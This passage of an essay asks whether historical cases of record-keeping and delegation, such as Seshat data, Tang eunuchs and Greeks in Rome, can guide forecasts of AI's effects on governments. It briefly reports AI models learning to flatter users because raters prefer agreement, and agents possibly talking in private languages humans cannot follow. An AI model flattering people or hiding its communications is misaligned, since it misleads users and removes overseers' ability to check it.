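The evidence carries over best for storage. A fire can destroy a government's only copy of a register whether it is on paper or on disk, as South Korea's officials found in 2025. A language model stores information in a less familiar way. Qadri and colleagues contrast it with a library catalogue, which directs readers to a document whose source they can judge. A model produces an answer from patterns in its training text, without a source. Even if the software first retrieves some documents, the user reads the model's rewording of them. An Inka official who doubted a total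 could look for the same sums on the cords from the level below, but an official who doubts a model's summary can check it only if the office has kept the files and someone still knows how to read them.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Tang emperors, after a great rebellion in the eighth century, used palace eunuchs to get military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, which let them influence which problems the emperor treated as urgent. Software that ranks documents for a minister is in a similar position. The Tang court is only one case, but the mechanism seems general, since it requires only that a ruler has more to read than time to read it.

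The history of how rulers used information is more useful for understanding AI monitoring than the history of how much they could collect. The Spanish Crown used its knowledge of silver output to replace intermediaries in Mexico, while French governments needed a political agreement before they could raise more revenue from a detailed land survey. Both results could hold whether clerks or software process the information. The Qing emperors' shortage of inspectors is less likely to recur, because software can examine every account at little extra cost, though someone still has to check the software.

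The evidence that writing helped Mesopotamian temples administer labour is no guide to what happens when a government delegates decisions to a machine, because tablets and cords did not make decisions. The closest precedents are rulers who delegated decisions to people. Using cases from the Qin, Tang and Ming dynasties, Niu argues that real power can pass to whoever selects the evidence and drafts the decision, even if the ruler still signs it. Niu treats these cases as a "mechanism template" for AI in government.

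The historical patterns don't always fit AI. In 207 BCE the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. The rest were too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with AI models that learn to agree with users because the people who rate their answers during training prefer agreement. But Zhao Gao gained power by keeping the emperor ignorant, whereas the people who rate a model's answers gain nothing from being misled. A developer who notices the problem therefore has good reason to correct it, although one whose customers enjoy flattery may be slower to do so.

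Niu also finds that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu suspects that such governments deal with failures internally, out of public view. But the figures would look the same if these governments actually had fewer failures, and Niu acknowledges that the figures do not measure safety itself.

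The history of military technology is more relevant than the history of writing to software that acts, especially weapons. In the 2022 Seshat study of why societies grew, iron and cavalry were the strongest predictor, while the effect of record-keeping was not statistically significant. The expected effect of AI on the size of states is therefore large if we class it as a military technology and small if we class it as an information technology, and the historical data can't show which classification is right. Cavalry also needed riders, and farmers to feed the horses, so it is a poor precedent for an army that needs few people.

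The most important difference may be that writing was expensive because it needed scribes, while AI could let governments manage with fewer staff. If registers weakened old states because clerks used up the revenue, a technology that replaces clerks should make states stronger. If registers weakened states by driving away taxpaying farmers, the effect of AI depends on whether governments still need their taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could do without them. Such a government might be less fragile but treat its people worse.

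### Beyond the range of the data

Even where the functions match, modern states lie far outside the range of most of the data. Carmel (2023) reports in *Human societal development* that the population of the largest polity has grown from hundreds to billions over the past 12,000 years, and that connections within polities have multiplied mainly in the last few centuries. The data that Shin and colleagues used stop just before each region industrialised. Seshat now lists some later states, including the British Empire from 1850 to 1968, but Wolpert and Harper do not think the databank is designed to explain modern industrial societies.

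The growth equation from the 2022 study shows how extrapolation can go wrong. For a modern country that harvests 8 tonnes of grain per hectare, has farmed for 6,000 years and has both iron and cavalry, the equation gives an eventual population of about 120 million. Without cavalry, the figure falls to about 50 million. Cavalry no longer affects how large a country can become, though the equation may describe the ancient world well.

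At least one pattern in the data no longer holds. Nauru, an independent island country of about 12,000 people, has written laws, banking and the internet. Shin and colleagues thought a society that small could not have such sophisticated information processing. Kohler and colleagues defended the model in the case of the Maya by suggesting that its thresholds may apply to whole networks. The same defence might work for Nauru, which got these tools from much larger societies. But a government can't use thresholds for networks to predict what AI will do to one country.

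The ceiling on Seshat's codes is another obstacle. A government that pays pensions electronically scores no higher for money than China's Song dynasty, which got the top score for its paper currency in the eleventh century. The ceiling does not explain the cluster of complex societies in the historical data, because in Shin and colleagues' simulations a ceiling alone would have put that cluster at the very top of the scale, and the real cluster is lower. It would be a much bigger problem in a study of present-day states. Nearly all of them would get the top scores for writing and money, and a score that is the same everywhere can't explain why some states do better than others. Wolpert and Harper compare Seshat's complexity scores to sorting modern computers into strong, moderate and weak, which leaves out what each computer is calculating.

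Century-long time steps are also too long for studying AI. Between 1850 and 1968, British officials went from the early telegraph to electronic computers. A dataset with one row per century could record the arrival of computers, the internet and AI agents as a single change. A historical effect that took three centuries to appear, even if real, may be of little use to a government planning for the next ten years.

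There are also few independent cases. People invented writing independently only about four times, and AI may provide even fewer separate tests. Even if a hundred governments adopt AI, many will buy models from the same few companies and copy each other's methods. If one popular model has a serious flaw, dozens of governments could fail in the same way, and those failures would count as only one independent case.

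Researchers have begun to test one theory from the same field on modern states. Structural-demographic theory, developed mainly for agrarian societies, attributes political crises to falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state short of money. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works mainly about this theory, of which 16 applied it to a case and only two set out to test it. One of these two, by Georgescu, tested it on industrialised societies and found conditions that limit its use outside agrarian ones. Nobody appears to have tested the theories about record-keeping in this way.

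### How far weak evidence should change a forecast

Evidence of doubtful relevance can still justify changing an estimate. Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 1 that heavy use of AI makes governments more fragile, and a new study then finds that ancient states with better records failed more often than others of the same size. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this finding is if the claim about AI is true than if it is false.

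Suppose the ratio is 1.5 if the history is relevant to AI. If it is irrelevant, the finding is equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1. With a 30 percent chance that the history is relevant, the combined ratio is

0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15.

The odds become 1.15 to 1, and the probability rises from 50 percent to about 53 percent (1.15 ÷ 2.15). If the chance of relevance is 80 percent, the combined ratio is 1.4 and the probability is 58 percent. This calculation assumes that, if the claim about AI is false, the finding is equally probable whether or not the history is relevant. The table also includes a much stronger historical finding, with a ratio of 5.

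| Chance that the history is relevant | Probability after weak evidence (ratio 1.5) | Probability after strong evidence (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 53% | 69% |
| 80% | 58% | 81% |
| 100% | 60% | 83% |

With weak evidence, even complete relevance raises the probability only to 60 percent. In this example, someone who starts with weak evidence and a 30 percent chance of relevance would learn more from a better historical study than from settling the argument about relevance. Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 5 adds about 15 percentage points to the probability, while raising the chance of relevance to 80 percent adds about 5.

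The calculation assumes that history is either relevant or useless, but history could also mislead. If clerks' wages were what weakened ancient states, the finding might be a reason to expect AI to strengthen modern ones. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the pattern carries over, a 50 percent chance that it is irrelevant and a 20 percent chance that it reverses, and that the ratio for a reversal is 1 ÷ 1.5. The combined ratio is then about 1.08, and the probability rises only to 52 percent.

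Counting the same evidence twice causes the opposite error. If two papers analyse the same Seshat codes, a reader who treats them as independent will use a ratio of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) when 1.5 would be more accurate. At 30 percent relevance, double counting raises the result from 53 percent to 58. Even 1.5 may be too high, because historians' uneven knowledge of short-lived and non-literate states could produce the finding by itself.

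### Greeks in Rome

Many people who argue from history to AI use a single vivid case instead of a dataset. *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire* (Gupta, 2026) looks at how Romans delegated intellectual, political and military work, and considers what this might mean for people who let AI do more of their thinking. The intellectual work went largely to Greeks, many of them enslaved, who served as doctors, tutors, architects, secretaries and accountants. Traditionalists such as Cato the Elder objected to Greek doctors, but Romans, especially the army, wanted effective medicine. Julius Caesar gave Greek doctors citizenship in 46 BCE, and Augustus exempted them from taxes after one of them cured him.

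Gupta thinks this worked well, mainly because Romans kept control of law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate. Some Greek freedmen did become very powerful. Narcissus and Pallas made fortunes as administrators under the emperor Claudius, and both were eventually put to death. Later emperors gave many of these posts to Romans of the equestrian class, who had careers and public reputations to protect.

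The harm came later, as people in the Latin West gradually forgot Greek and lost contact with the Greek-speaking East. They could no longer read many of the scientific and philosophical texts they had relied on. Scribes would skip a Greek passage and note in Latin that it was Greek and could not be read. Gupta concludes that delegating intellectual work is safe as long as people can understand and redo it themselves. He worries that AI agents may come to work with each other in formal or private languages that no human can follow.

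The essay suggests a useful precaution, making sure that some people can still do the work without AI, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. Of 48 people from imperial Rome whose DNA researchers analysed, only two resembled the region's Iron Age inhabitants. This shows large-scale migration, but DNA can't show who kept the accounts. The freedmen Narcissus and Pallas died only after Claudius did, under Nero, so their deaths are better evidence of the dangers of a change of ruler than of steady supervision. Emperors could also control freedmen by threatening to kill them, which wouldn't work on software.

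A different choice of case would have suggested a different lesson. Rulers of medieval Egypt relied on enslaved soldiers called Mamluks, who took power in 1250. A long enough search through history will find both successes and disasters, so finding one of either is weak evidence. Suppose ten states delegated important work to outsiders. If each had a 70 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If each had only a 30 percent chance, the probability of at least one success would still be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Finding a success is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Success in a single state picked at random would be about 2.3 times as likely (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

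### What might still carry over

Inferences about mechanisms are the most likely to survive these objections, because they do not require a modern state to resemble an ancient one in every respect. People who select and summarise information for a ruler can gain power over decisions, as Tang messengers did. Better monitoring helps a central government most when it can act on what it learns, as the Spanish Crown could in Mexico. A skill that few people have can disappear along with the institution that employs them, as the scribes' skill did in Mycenaean Greece. These mechanisms give a government things to check before it adopts AI, but they do not provide the probability that a state will fail or the population at which it will need better software.

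Defenders of historical forecasting reply that a weak base rate is better than none. Predicting what AI will do to governments requires some idea of what usually happens, and someone who rejects data on hundreds of states may end up relying on a single example, such as Rome. Turchin argues that people can be unpredictable as individuals and still behave in regular ways as populations, much as the random motion of molecules produces the laws of thermodynamics. In 2010 he forecast growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report that Turchin and Andrey Korotayev later found a sharp increase in riots and anti-government demonstrations in all the countries they examined.

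The forecast supports Turchin and Korotayev's theory because it could have failed. But they were judging their own theory, and the 2008 financial crisis had already given people other reasons to protest. The general argument for base rates is sound as long as forecasters give weak evidence little weight and look for more relevant cases. A base rate from ancient states could do harm if it distracted a government from better evidence about its own computer systems.

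More relevant cases may exist in the past two centuries. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) compares AI with the railways and telegraphs of 1850 to 1920, the spread of statistics up to 1946, and the computers of the following four decades. Researchers could record when each government adopted these technologies, then track its staff numbers, tax revenue and stability year by year. The governments would not be independent cases, and few modern states have collapsed, so such a study would be better at measuring effects on state capacity than on survival. But it would include computers that calculated taxes and benefits automatically, which resemble AI much more than early writing does.
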